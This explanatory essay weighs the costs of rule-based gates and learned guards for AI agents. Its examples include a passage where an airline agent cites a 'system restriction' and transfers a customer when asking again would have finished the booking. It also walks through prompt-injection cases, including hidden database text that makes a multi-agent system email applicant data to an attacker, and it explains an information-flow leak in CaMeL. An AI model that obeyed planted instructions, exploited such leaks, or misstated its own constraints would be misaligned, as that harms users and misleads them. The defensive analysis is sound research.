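Conversations with the gate still took 1.2 seconds longer than conversations with no guard. The gate's check takes only a few microseconds, so the delay probably comes from the agent working out what to do after a refusal. Rules can also make people wait. One airline rule requires the customer's explicit agreement before any change to a booking, and it caused 61% of the gate's 226 refusals. A real customer would take longer to answer than the simulated one did.

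### Building the rules

Compiling the airline policy with a leading commercial model cost Yu and colleagues $1.02. An open model on their own machine compiled it with no usage charge, and its rules worked about as well. But this is only part of the cost of building the gate. Before the compiler could run, a person had to define every condition that a rule might use, such as "the fare is basic economy", and write code to evaluate it. The airline, retail and telecom tests needed 34 such conditions, along with tables of which tools can satisfy each condition and which fields it reads. Yu and colleagues don't report how many hours this took.

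The compiled rules also needed checking. In a separate trial, the team turned off all the automatic checks on the drafts, and eight of the airline's 14 rules and three of the retailer's five could never work as intended. A firm that paid only for the dollar's worth of model calls and skipped the checks would get a gate where most of the rules didn't work as intended.

Writing rules by hand avoids some of these faults but takes longer, and engineers tend to stop early. Hong and colleagues hand-coded 23 of the 88 rules in their medical policy, according to Mondl and colleagues, whose automatic translation covered more of it. The result was very strict, as described below.

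Some designs protect an agent by changing how it works. The best known, *CaMeL*, aims to stop prompt injection by keeping trusted instructions apart from untrusted data. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, one language model sees only the user's request and writes a short program listing the steps to take. A second language model reads the untrusted material, such as emails or web pages, but has no tools. Ordinary code then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks written policies before each tool call. If a user asks for a summary of some meeting notes to go to a colleague, hidden text in the notes might distort the summary, but it cannot add a step that sends the notes to a stranger, because the program was complete before any model read the notes.

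This takes much more engineering than a cap on refunds. The first model has to plan around outputs it will never see, so someone must describe in advance what each tool returns. The code that tracks data is also easy to get wrong. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found a leak in CaMeL's version. Suppose an attacker wants to learn whether a customer's balance is above a certain figure. CaMeL blocks an email if the decision to send it depends directly on the balance. But it marks a variable as secret only when a step that depends on the secret changes that variable. An attacker can arrange for a variable to stay unchanged exactly when the balance is high, and for the email to be sent only if the variable is unchanged. CaMeL still treats the variable as public, so it allows the email, which reveals the answer. Garby and colleagues built an alternative with a computer-checked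 proof that it prevents leaks of this kind. Most firms could not afford to produce such strong assurance themselves.

A fallback can cost even more in a physical product. A car's fallback has to be able to drive, as Nvidia's second driving stack does, so it amounts to a separate product.

### Upkeep

Written rules refer to particular tools, fields and procedures, so they can stop working when any of these change. In Yu and colleagues' test of their gate on office work, the compiler wrote a rule against unknown recipients and attached it to several tools that had no field named "recipient". In one email tool, for example, the field was named "recipients". The rule had nothing to check, so it let every call through. All 15 successful attacks on the team-messaging agent passed through a rule with this fault. In the airline version of the gate, the same kind of mismatch instead blocks the tool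 permanently.

The fault here was present from the start, but an engineer could easily introduce the same fault by renaming a field in a later update. Code can detect it in milliseconds by comparing the names in the rules with those in the tools, if someone reruns the comparison after every update.

Comparing names does not catch a rule whose meaning is wrong. A telecom policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before asking the customer to pay. The compiler turned this into a ban on asking for payment while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should ask. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying old conversations through the gate. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended successfully. The same condition was correct for the tool that restores a phone line, where it blocked none of 44 calls. The replay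 costs almost nothing to run, but it needs records of past conversations, and someone still has to decide which calls were wrongly blocked.

Changes to a product's structure can also undo a guarantee. Peters-Gill and colleagues used CaMeL to protect each agent in a three-agent system. One agent read a database of job applicants, another sent messages, and a third coordinated them. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of the applicants, but hidden text in the database contained an instruction to send the data to an attacker's address as well. The coordinating agent correctly treated the database text as untrusted, but included it in its instructions to the messaging agent. The messaging agent trusted everything in those instructions and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

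The team fixed this by adding a separate channel for untrusted data between agents. In its wider tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL protecting each agent separately, and never with the new channel. The 0.2% is small, but a firm that split one protected agent into three would have lost its guarantee without changing any rules.

Learned guards need upkeep too. Li and colleagues argue that firms' rules change faster than anyone can retrain a guard, which is why newer guards take the policy as input each time they run. Such a guard may still not follow an edit to the policy. Li and colleagues took examples that broke a rule, deleted only that rule from the policy, and ran the guards again, so that the correct verdict was now "safe". DynaGuard-8B, a model trained specifically to follow written policies, switched to that verdict in only 36% of cases. A small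 general model that reasoned first switched in 82%. Merely reordering the policy's items lowered DynaGuard-8B's accuracy by 7.4 points. A learned guard may thus keep enforcing a rule that the firm has repealed, whereas a fixed rule stops applying once an engineer deletes it.

None of these studies reports upkeep in hours or money, but upkeep must cost more than running a plain gate. At 3 microseconds per decision, a million decisions take three seconds of computing, which costs far less than an engineer who spends one hour a month on the rules.

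### Lost function

Yu and colleagues also measured how much useful work a gate stops an agent from doing. They used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces in which agents carry out ordinary tasks while attackers plant instructions in the files and messages the agents read. The most important rule in each workplace let the agent act only on recipients, links or files that the user had named, though the banking rule also allowed people the user had paid before.

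| Type of work | Attacks that succeeded, without / with gate | Harmless tasks completed, without / with gate |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 10.0% / 3.6% | 75.0% / 70.0% |
| Banking | 46.5% / 0% | 79.2% / 70.8% |
| Email, files and calendar | 7.3% / 0% | 87.5% / 65.0% |
| Team messaging | 70.5% / 0% | 90.5% / 14.3% |

The losses in travel and banking are small enough to be chance, but those in the other two are not. In banking, users usually say whom they want to pay. In team messaging, a user might ask the agent to summarise an article a colleague has posted and send the summary round. The agent has to find the link by reading messages, which is also how it would find an attacker's link, and the rule can't tell the two links apart.

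None of the other defences tested on the banking tasks stopped every attack, whether they reduced function less or more. Repeating the user's request to the model did not reduce function, but 32% of attacks still succeeded. Removing tools that seemed unnecessary for the task reduced function by 21 points, and 12% of attacks succeeded. Progent, which has a language model write new rules for each request, reduced function by 17 points, and 5.6% of attacks succeeded.

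No firm would sell a messaging assistant that completes only one task in seven. It would have to rewrite the rule, withdraw the assistant or turn the gate off, as developers did in Mondl and colleagues' field testing. The medical policy that the team translated shows how easily rules can become that restrictive. When the team replayed recordings of ordinary tasks, the policy blocked between 94% and 100% of the runs in which the agent tried to change a patient's record. The two rules that fired most often required the agent to restate who the patient was and to get confirmation before any change. An agent in live use could have asked for confirmation and tried again, so the real loss of completed tasks would be smaller. The size of that loss is unknown because the team measured how much of the written policy the rules covered, not task success.

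A single refusal can also keep an agent from finishing a task that the firm wanted done. In one of Yu and colleagues' airline conversations, a customer agreed to a booking, and the booking tool then failed because of a formatting error. The agent corrected the error and tried again, but the gate refused because the customer's agreement covered only one attempt. The rule exists because an agent that retries on its own might book something the customer never approved. Here the agent could have completed the booking by asking the customer again, but it told the customer about a "system restriction" and transferred the conversation to a member of staff.

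Yu and colleagues cite a main published result in which CaMeL lowered task success from 84% to 77%, and losses of 3 to 32 points across six model configurations. The loss depends heavily on which parts of the design are switched on. Garby and colleagues found that enabling CaMeL's policy checks halved the share of banking tasks it completed. Without the checks, hidden text still cannot add steps to the agent's program, but it may change the data those steps use, such as the account number on a payment.

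Newer results are more encouraging. Garby and colleagues' agent, Randori, kept its checks on throughout and completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its checks off. It resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The comparison does not measure Randori's loss relative to an unprotected agent, but it suggests that much of CaMeL's loss came from its particular design. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the loss from their multi-agent version shrank as models became more capable, and was modest for the strongest. They ran those tests with no policies configured, so their figure excludes the loss from policy checks, which was large in Garby and colleagues' experiment.

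Learned guards also block useful work, though sometimes less than fixed rules do. On AgentDojo, StepGuard cut successful attacks from 25.1% to 1.2%, and the agent completed about as many harmless tasks as before. On AgentDyn, a harder set of tasks, completion fell from 73.3% to 66.7%. On AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests, completion of harmless tasks fell from 70.9% to 52.8%. Zheng and colleagues used a different agent from Yu and colleagues, so the AgentDojo results are not directly comparable. Even so, a firm that could tolerate an occasional successful attack would have good reason to prefer the learned guard for team messaging.

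Written rules can also help an agent complete more tasks. In the airline tests, Yu and colleagues' gate raised the share of successful attempts from 39.2% to 47.6%, although the gain was statistically clear only when they counted tasks completed on two, three or four attempts in a row. A forbidden cancellation would have failed the task anyway, and refusing it gave the agent a chance to find a permitted alternative. In the retail tests, the success rate went from 52.4% to 50.2%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Rules reduce a product's usefulness only slightly when they forbid actions that would have counted as mistakes, but they reduce it a lot when they forbid something the product exists to do.

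### A worked example

Suppose an agent makes a million tool calls a month. Ten of them are harmful and cost the firm $5,000 each, or $50,000 in total. A gate would stop all ten. Its upkeep costs $15,000 a month, and it wrongly blocks 0.5% of calls. Each false block costs $4 in staff time and lost sales, so 5,000 of them cost $20,000. The gate costs $35,000 in total and prevents $50,000 of harm, which leaves the firm $15,000 better off.

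If the gate wrongly blocks 1% of calls instead, the false blocks cost $40,000 and the total rises to $55,000. The firm would now save $5,000 a month by removing the gate, even though the gate still stops every harmful call. In general, a gate that stops all the harm is worth keeping if

*H* × *L* > *U* + *f* × *N* × *c*,

where *H* is the number of harmful calls, *L* the loss from each, *U* the cost of upkeep, *f* the share of calls wrongly blocked, *N* the total number of calls, and *c* the cost of each false block. With these figures, the two sides are equal when *f* is 0.875%.

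The threshold is this low because harmful calls are rare. At a false-block rate of 0.5%, the gate blocks 500 harmless calls for every harmful one it stops. AgentSpec's rate of 3.4% looked good in the robot tests, but in this example it would cost about $136,000 a month in false blocks. Robot instructions differ from tool calls, so a firm would have to measure the rate on its own traffic.

The formula leaves out computing because its cost is small compared with that of upkeep or false blocks, even for a learned guard. The gate would need three seconds of computing a month. A learned guard as fast as StepGuard would need about 167 hours, more than 100,000 times as much, which would cost $500 if a suitable processor rents for $3 an hour.

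Better models weaken the case for a gate. If training reduces harmful calls from ten a month to six, the gate prevents only $30,000 of harm but still costs $35,000 at a false-block rate of 0.5%. It breaks even at seven harmful calls a month. A firm may not know whether its gate prevents more harm than it costs, especially if most of the harm comes from rare, large losses. One $600,000 accident a year averages $50,000 a month, the same as ten harmful calls, but the firm might see only false blocks for the first eleven months.

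The firm can also cut the gate's cost without removing it. Suppose all ten harmful calls involve moving money or deleting data, and only 100,000 of the million calls do either. If the gate checks only those calls, a false-block rate of 1% produces 1,000 false blocks, which cost $4,000. With the same upkeep, the total is $19,000, compared with $50,000 of harm prevented. The firm could also make each false block cheaper, for example by letting the user confirm an unusual payment instead of waiting for staff. At $2 per false block, even the original gate with its 1% rate would cost $35,000 and be worth keeping. These sums assume that the firm pays for the harm, and the result can change when someone else does.

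## Why demonstrations and benchmarks favour products without fixed limits

To work out whether the refund gate pays for itself, a retailer needs to know how many harmful calls the agent would make without it. A retailer that is still choosing an agent rarely knows this. It has a sales demonstration, some published scores and perhaps a few weeks' trial. One explanation of why firms drop fixed limits starts from this lack of information. It has three premises:

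1. Buyers and investors judge AI products by demonstrations and average scores.
2. A fixed limit affects these only when it refuses something or slows it down.
3. The harm that the limit prevents is rare, so it almost never turns up in a demonstration or a test.

If all three premises are true, a product without the limit will look at least as good as one with it, even when it is worse, and a seller can gain customers by removing the limit. The third premise is mostly arithmetic and is well supported, but there is much less evidence for the first.

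### How rare failures stay hidden

If an agent makes a harmful error once in 10,000 uses, it has a 99% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰) of getting through 100 demonstrations without one, but it will make about 100 such errors over a million uses.

Medical researchers have the same problem with rare side effects, and they use a rule of thumb for it. As *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains, if *n* patients take a drug and none has a given side effect, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is 3/*n*. The rule comes from the same calculation as the earlier estimate for Opus 5's 129 browser scenarios, with *p* as the failure rate:

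(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *np* ≈ 3 when *p* is small. After 100 clean demonstrations, a buyer can therefore conclude only that the failure rate is probably below 3%, which is 300 times the agent's actual rate. Lowering that upper bound to one in 10,000 would require 30,000 clean trials.

The rule covers only failures that somebody would have noticed, and an audience would probably not notice a refund sent to the wrong customer's card. It also applies only if the trials resemble real use, but the seller usually picks the requests in a demonstration.

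The drawbacks of a gate are much easier to see than its benefits. In the earlier worked example, an agent made ten harmful calls in a million, and a gate that wrongly blocked 0.5% of calls saved the firm $15,000 a month. Suppose the firm first tries the agent on 5,000 calls, with and without the gate. With the gate, it will see about 25 false blocks. Without it, there is a 95% chance that the firm will see no harmful calls, in which case the gate will appear to have only drawbacks.

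A learned guard has the same disadvantage, since it too is noticeable in a trial only when it refuses or delays something. On this argument, there should be pressure against guards in general. The pressure should be stronger against written rules where they block more harmless requests than a trained model would, as Yu and colleagues' gate did when it stopped most of a team-messaging agent's ordinary work. Tests also undervalue a guarantee. A learned guard that misses one attack in 1,000 has about a 90% chance of stopping every attack in a random test of 100, and so getting the same score as a gate that misses none.

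Benchmarks, standard sets of test questions or tasks, are larger than demonstrations but often still too small to reveal rare failures. On a 500-question safety test, a model that fails once in 1,000 uses has a 61% chance of a perfect score, and one that fails once in 10,000 has a 95% chance. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) makes the same point by calculating expected failures as the number of uses times the failure rate. Over a million uses, the first model would fail about 1,000 times and the second about 100 times.

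Sellers have trouble measuring rare failures too. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes sampling a model before and after extra training on secure examples. Both versions failed so rarely that a small sample gave only upper limits on the failure rates, and the researchers could not tell whether the training had helped. They propose making the failure artificially more common, measuring it, and using the result to calculate the normal rate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from small tests to the most extreme cases a large deployment would produce, because running millions or billions of test queries costs too much. Such methods weaken the claim that nobody can see rare failures in advance, but a developer is much better placed to use them than a customer at a sales meeting.

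### Scores from a single try

A demonstration usually shows one attempt at each task, and many benchmark scores are also based on single attempts. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested how much inconsistency this hides. Their benchmark has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The team scored 18 models first on how often a single answer was right, and then on whether they were consistently right across repeated tries and variants.

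The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to answer consistently, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Any small error rate would produce much of this drop, since four independent answers that are each 97% likely to be right will all be right only 89% of the time. The result is still useful to a buyer, because a firm that automates a task needs it to work every time, and a single-try score of 97% overstates how close a model is to that.

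Kelly and colleagues chose their original questions partly because at least one of five older models had failed them, so the benchmark probably overstates how unreliable models are on ordinary work. *EarthRecord* (2026), a test of questions about land and satellite images, found a smaller drop. When the six leading models had to be correct in all three runs rather than in a single run, their scores fell by 6.8 percentage points on mapping questions and 2.4 on questions they could compute from recorded data.

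Weaker models were far less consistent. GPT-6 Luna answered about 40% of the questions correctly on a single run. Over three runs, it answered 63% correctly at least once but only 19% correctly every time. A seller who could rerun a demonstration and show the best of three attempts would present a success rate of 63%, more than three times the 19% that a customer who needs consistent answers would get.

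Repeating a test can also change a model's safety score. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B, an old, small model, by collecting 20 responses to each prompt under varied settings. For about 7.5% of prompts, the verdict on a single response differed from the majority verdict across the 20. A current model may well be more consistent.

These results support the premise that average scores hide unreliable performance. They are weaker evidence that a fixed limit would help, because a policy gate cannot make a model count mugs correctly and can only restrict what happens after a wrong count.

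### Tesla's published safety figures

Sellers also publish statistics from real use, which ought to reveal rare failures if the product has enough users. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system, or FSD, which steers, accelerates and brakes while a driver watches, covered nearly two billion miles in 2025. The dispute over its safety figures is about what Tesla compares those miles with.

For much of 2025, Tesla's leaders said that FSD was ten times safer than human drivers. Reuters (2026) found that Tesla had compared its own crashes in which an airbag deployed with federal figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed away. Many tow-away crashes are too mild to set off an airbag. Marco Benedetti, a former statistician at the US road safety agency, redid the calculation for Reuters using airbag crashes for both Tesla and human drivers, and the advantage fell from about ten times to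 about three.

Benedetti did not conclude that FSD is three times safer, because the comparison has other faults. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average US vehicle 12.8, so part of the difference comes from features such as automatic emergency braking that most new cars have. Tesla counts a crash only if FSD was on within the previous five seconds, while the federal reporting rule uses 30 seconds. Drivers also tend to avoid using the system in difficult traffic. Ten of the 11 traffic-safety researchers Reuters consulted called the figures misleading marketing. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, one of the critics, the safety engineer Koopman, had already dismissed Tesla's November 2025 safety report as "marketing puffery".

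Tesla did not answer Reuters' detailed questions, but it argues on its website that the towed-vehicle data match the severity of its own major collisions better than the alternatives, since one other federal source consists mostly of minor crashes and another covers only fatal ones. That is a fair reason to reject those two sources, but it does not justify comparing airbag crashes with all towed-vehicle crashes, because the data Tesla chose also identify the crashes in which airbags deployed.

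Tesla's better reply is that the most valid comparison is with Teslas that people drive themselves. *Article 39*, a set of Tesla studies supporting its application for European approval, makes this comparison. Cars using FSD had 40% fewer major collisions per mile on local streets and 69% fewer on main roads than manually driven Teslas with modern safety features. This comparison deals with the mismatched crash definitions and most of the difference in age, but it also gives a much smaller advantage, roughly 1.7 to 3.2 times. Against Tesla's oldest cars, which lack those features, the reduction is 71% to 90%, which shows how much the headline figure depends on the baseline.

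Tesla acknowledges that these studies do not control for traffic, weather, time of day or how difficult the driving was, and calls the results associations, not causal estimates. They also measure the system and an attentive driver together. A collision that the driver prevents by braking does not appear in the statistics. The figures therefore do not show how safe the software would be alone, or how many crashes a written check on its commands would prevent.

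Tesla reports that its European road tests covered over 793,000 miles in eight countries with no collisions due to FSD's performance. By the 3/*n* rule, we can be 95% confident that the rate of such collisions is below about one per 264,000 miles. A person driving 12,000 miles a year would take 22 years to cover 264,000 miles, so the test record is compatible with a collision rate that many drivers would find unacceptable. Customers have since driven far more miles, and Thai (2026) reports Tesla's claim of 5.2 times fewer collisions than manual driving over 65 million kilometres in five EU countries.

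Tesla uses these averages to argue against fixed limits. It describes FSD as incompatible with "rules-based, deterministic regulations" and asks for exemptions from several, including one that would let the car exceed the detected speed limit to keep up with traffic. Tesla says that in 708 samples in which the car was speeding, it drove no faster than the median surrounding vehicle in 98% of high-speed cases. Matching traffic may be safer than driving much slower than everyone else, but comparing the car with other speeding cars doesn't show how often a lower speed would have saved someone in a rare crash.

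Customers can't check much of this. In June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) about Tesla's safety figures. They called buyers' lack of information "a classic market failure" (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). NHTSA collects crash reports but does not require companies to report miles driven, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate. It also does not require anyone to verify published safety claims. The senators add that a crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it, so Tesla's data may omit some of the worst crashes. According to Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (2026), Tesla did not respond to requests for comment and NHTSA said it was reviewing the letter.

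Tesla evidently expected the figures to matter to buyers and investors. Its chief financial officer told investors that being "10x safer" would drive sales, and its board chair repeated the claim at the shareholder meeting that approved Elon Musk's pay package. Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading 'Full Self-Driving' safety data to European regulators* (2026) reports that Tesla also gave the disputed statistics to Swedish and Dutch regulators.

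Former employees told Reuters that before Tesla unveiled its Cybercab at a film studio in 2024, staff tested the cars on the route every night for weeks and spent hundreds of hours labelling kerbs and road markings. Before the Austin robotaxi launch, staff did similar work for a small zone, and human monitors rode in the cars. These preparations are a kind of limit, and the former employees said Tesla could not provide them on a broad scale. A demonstration can therefore benefit from limits that the product for sale won't have.

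Competition does not always produce flattering statistics. Reuters found that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, compares its cars with human drivers in the same cities, adjusts for the type of road, and publishes in peer-reviewed journals with outside researchers.

### How firms choose AI products

Evidence on how businesses choose is thin, and much of it comes from vendors. *The State of Agentic AI & Automation* (Wolff, 2026) describes a survey, commissioned by the software company Jitterbit, of more than 1,500 IT decision-makers at large organisations in the US, the UK and Brazil. Respondents could pick up to three criteria that influenced their final decision to buy. Of these respondents, 47.3% chose "AI accountability", 42.6% speed of implementation, 37.7% the vendor's reputation or an existing relationship, 36.5% total cost, and 36% ready-made integration with existing systems (Jitterbit,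 2026).

This counts against the premise that buyers look only at performance, but doesn't refute it. Respondents may name accountability because it sounds responsible, and they may mean anything from an audit log to a responsive vendor. The published list has no option for demonstrations or benchmark scores, so the survey can't rank them against accountability. The second most popular answer, speed of implementation, works against any safeguard that takes time to set up.

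Many firms run a pilot before they commit. The investment firm William Blair's *Beyond the Hype Measuring True Enterprise AI Agent Adoption* argues that pilots rarely show whether AI can handle the complexity of a real enterprise. This is an analyst's judgement, not based on failure counts, but it agrees with the arithmetic of the 5,000-call trial. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* advises people to ignore benchmark scores and test a model on the work they need done. That is a good way to find common failures and estimate false blocks, but it won't find an error that happens once in 10,000 uses unless the buyer runs a very large test or deliberately tries to cause the error.

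None of this shows that sellers lose business because of fixed limits. Evidence of that would be records of contracts that went to a competitor because a gate refused something in a trial.

### When a limit helps to sell a product

A seller can demonstrate a fixed limit in a few minutes. The retailer asks the agent for a $340 refund, claims that a manager approved it, watches the gate block the call, and then reads the rule. A seller who relied on training alone would need 30,000 trials without a failure to support a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000. In this respect, a fixed limit is easier to sell than a well-trained model. However, the demonstration works only if the buyer has thought of the harm, and it does not show that every refund passes through the gate.

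Business buyers, unlike people buying a car, also have security specialists who can review a product and ask what an agent is able to do and what stops it, without waiting for a rare failure. These reviews are probably the strongest objection to the argument where the buyer would bear the loss, as with refunds. But reviewers still depend on the seller for information. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that the companies developing frontier models hold most of the privileged information, while firms across the economy deploy the tools. It also reports that emerging evaluation standards deal largely with how models behave and neglect the systems around them. A reviewer who follows such a standard could approve a model without ever examining its gate, unless a certifier or an insurer asks about it.

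A public failure can damage the seller's reputation, and the seller is more likely than any customer to anticipate one. Suppose 200 firms each use an agent 5,000 times, and it fails once in 10,000 uses. About 61% of the firms will see no failure, but the seller will have about 100 to study if customers report them. A seller that cares about its reputation then has a reason to add a limit that no customer asked for. However, embarrassment does not always lead a seller to add limits. Musk had to take over from FSD during a live-streamed drive in 2023, and Tesla kept developing the system. In 2025, a jury returned a $243 million verdict against Tesla over a fatal crash involving Autopilot, its older driver-assistance system. Tesla has appealed, and the sum is about 0.015% of the company's stock-market value, which Reuters puts at $1.6 trillion.

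Concern for reputation best motivates companies to prevent failures that are dramatic and easy to trace, such as a car crash. If a customer-service agent gives a customer's address to the wrong caller once in 10,000 conversations, the customer may never find out, and the retailer may have no reason to investigate.

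## The bitter-lesson argument, premise by premise

Pressure against fixed limits comes from buyers who can't see rare failures, and also from engineers, because many of them believe that better models make hand-written parts obsolete. They usually trace this belief to a short essay by Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for work on reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding its successes.

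### Sutton's essay

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use more computation beat methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. He attributed this to the falling price of computing. Research projects are short, so researchers plan as if their computing power were fixed. If it were, the best way to improve a program would be to add human knowledge of the task. But within a few years researchers can afford far more computing, and programs that can use it overtake those that rely on human knowledge.

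Sutton gives four examples. The chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in human understanding of the game. The same pattern appeared in Go 20 years later, when programs combined search with learning from games they played against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical programs beat programs with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers used to write code that looked for edges and other features, but modern networks learn from images what to look for.

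In each field, built-in knowledge helped at first, progress then levelled off, and the breakthrough came from search and learning. Sutton accepts that the two approaches need not conflict, but in practice they do, because researchers have limited time and built-in knowledge tends to complicate a program in ways that make extra computing less useful.

All four examples are about how well a program does a task, such as winning games or recognising words, and none involves a limit on what the program may do with its answer.

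The roboticist Brooks, in *A Better Lesson*, replied a week later that the human work had only moved elsewhere. People design image-recognition networks to recognise an object anywhere in the picture, and people label the training images. Brooks also thought that networks performed worse because they lacked built-in knowledge. One network trained for driving read a stop sign with tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign, a mistake no human would make, because people know stop signs are red. Brooks's other main objection, that so much computing would be too expensive to be practical, has held up less well. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* notes that private investment in AI in the US alone could exceed $100 billion a year.

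### How the lesson reached product engineering

In an April 2024 lecture for *Stanford CS25*, a course on language models, the OpenAI researcher Hyung Won Chung turned the essay into practical advice. He argued that a method with more built-in structure performs better when computing power is scarce, but levels off as computing power grows, and a method with less structure passes it. He advised researchers to add the structure they need now, because the least structured method may not work at all until computing is much cheaper, and to remove it later. Chung thought that researchers neglect the removal because adding a component can earn them a publication and removing one usually doesn't.

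One of Chung's examples was a 2018 design that let a language model read its input in both directions, so that it could use later words to interpret earlier ones. As Chung remembered it, this raised scores on a question-answering test by about 20 points, but in Chung's experience it made little difference in larger models. It also slows a chatbot down, because the model must reprocess the earlier conversation at every turn.

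Lance Martin, an engineer, described applying this advice to an open-source research agent in July 2025. The first version, from late 2024, followed a fixed plan. One model split the user's question into report sections, and several others researched and wrote them in parallel. The agent did not call tools, because models at the time did so unreliably. Within months, models became good at calling tools, but the fixed plan kept Martin's agent from benefiting. Martin then let the agents plan their own research but still had them write separate sections, and the reports remained disjointed. The version that worked wrote the whole report in a single final step. Martin advises engineers to identify the assumptions about models in their designs, recheck them as models improve, and make the structure easy to remove.

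Andrew Qu, in *We Removed 80% of Our Agent's Tools*, reported a more dramatic result from Vercel, which hosts web applications. Vercel's internal agent, d0, turns employees' questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The old version had 17 tools for jobs such as searching the data catalogue, planning a query and checking its syntax. The new version has one tool that runs bash commands, which let the model search and read files directly, and another that runs SQL.

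| | 17 tools | 2 tools |
|---|---|---|
| Successful queries | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Average time | 274.8 s | 77.4 s |
| Average tokens | about 102,000 | about 61,000 |
| Average steps | about 12 | about 7 |

The test had only five queries. An agent that fails 45% of the time would still get all five right about one time in twenty, so the test is weak evidence of accuracy. The gain in speed is more convincing. Even without one query that took the old agent 724 seconds, it averaged about 160 seconds and the new agent about 60. Qu adds that the approach worked because Vercel's data files were clear and well documented.

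*Testing if "bash is all you need"* (Goyal, 2026), a follow-up by the AI-testing company Braintrust with help from Vercel, found that bash alone did much worse than direct SQL access. On questions about a collection of software bug reports and code changes, an agent with SQL got every answer right for $0.51, while one with bash got 52.7% right for $3.34. The gap narrowed after the two companies fixed slow software and corrected five of the test's questions. The most reliable agent had both tools and used file searches to check its SQL results, which took about twice as many tokens as SQL alone. Vercel's d0 also has both tools, so the two results are compatible.

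Other firms have made similar cuts. Raykar notes in *Artisanal shims for the bitter lesson age* that OpenAI shortened the system prompt of its coding agent from about 300 lines to about 100 when it released a new model.

### The extension to safety rules

PromptLayer's *Get Out of the Model's Way* (2026), from a company that sells tools for managing prompts, quotes Qu as linking Vercel's result to the bitter lesson. It includes guardrails and deterministic checks among the things engineers used to pile onto weak models. It still accepts constraints for work with a fixed format, and it recommends testing each new model before use. A firm that drops those qualifications arrives at a general argument against written safety rules:

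1. Better models overtake hand-built structure.
2. A safety rule is hand-built structure.
3. Keeping the rule caps the product's performance.
4. The firm should therefore remove the rule as models improve.

The history supports the first premise as a long-run trend, but a firm has to choose parts for a product it sells this year, and over that period structure can matter a great deal. Komesarook (2026), in *To Scaffold or Not to Scaffold*, cites a study in which better supporting software let a smaller Claude model outscore a larger one on a programming test, by 52.7% to 52.0%. *Agent Harness Engineering* (2026) describes a team that moved its coding agent from the top 30 to the top 5 of a benchmark by changing only the software around the model. The same article also supports the premise. One Claude model tended to finish its work too early as it neared what it took to be the limit on how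 much text it could handle, so engineers wrote code to prevent this. A later model largely lacked this tendency, which made the code useless.

*Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) offers the chess program Stockfish as a counterexample. Stockfish combines a hand-written search with a small trained network, and it beats Leela, a program that depends much more on its network. But Sutton counts search as one of the two general methods that benefit from more computing, so Stockfish is better evidence against the stronger claim that one trained model should do everything.

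### Instructions and limits

The second premise does not distinguish code that dictates how a model works from code that limits what its decisions can do. Martin's fixed plan specified how the model should write a report, whereas the refund gate restricts only which payments go out, however the model reaches its decision.

Sutton argues for leaving human knowledge out of programs because the world is endlessly complex, so a program that can make discoveries will do better than one that contains ours. But the retailer chose its $200 limit, and no program could discover, with any amount of computing, that it should be $200 rather than $250. AlphaZero taught itself chess and Go without human openings or strategy, but its engineers gave it the rules of each game. It could choose only legal moves, and it still overtook programs full of human expertise.

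Vercel made the same distinction in practice. It deleted the tools that guided how d0 built queries, but d0 still runs its commands in a sandbox. Vercel says d0 reaches the company's data through a read-only schema, so a bad query may mislead an employee but can't delete the sales records.

Some safety rules, though, contain knowledge about the world. A list of dangerous phrases is an attempt to describe harmful language by hand, much as early vision researchers tried to describe objects by their edges. AgentSpec's text-matching rules for the household robot had this weakness. The second premise is true of such rules, and firms have good reason to replace them with learned guards.

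In a comment on Brooks's reply, the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich wrote that built-in knowledge should rule out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones. Dietterich was discussing neural network design, and added that it is not at all obvious how to meet this standard. The standard also works for safety rules. The airline's cancellation gate met it because it made no wrong refusals, but the team-messaging gate did not meet it.

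### Whether a limit caps performance

Dietterich's standard also shows when the third premise is true. Let *A* be the set of actions open to an agent, *S* the smaller set that the rules permit, and *v*(*a*) the value of action *a*. For an agent that always picks the best action available, the rules cost

max *v*(*a*) over *A* − max *v*(*a*) over *S*.

The rules don't limit performance when the best action is in *S*, however capable the agent becomes. They do when *S* leaves that action out. An agent that sometimes chooses badly can do better with the rules than without them, as Yu and colleagues' airline agent did. Whether the rules appear to limit performance also depends on whose interests *v* includes. If a firm leaves out harm to strangers, an action that hurts them may look like the best one, and a rule against it will appear to limit performance.

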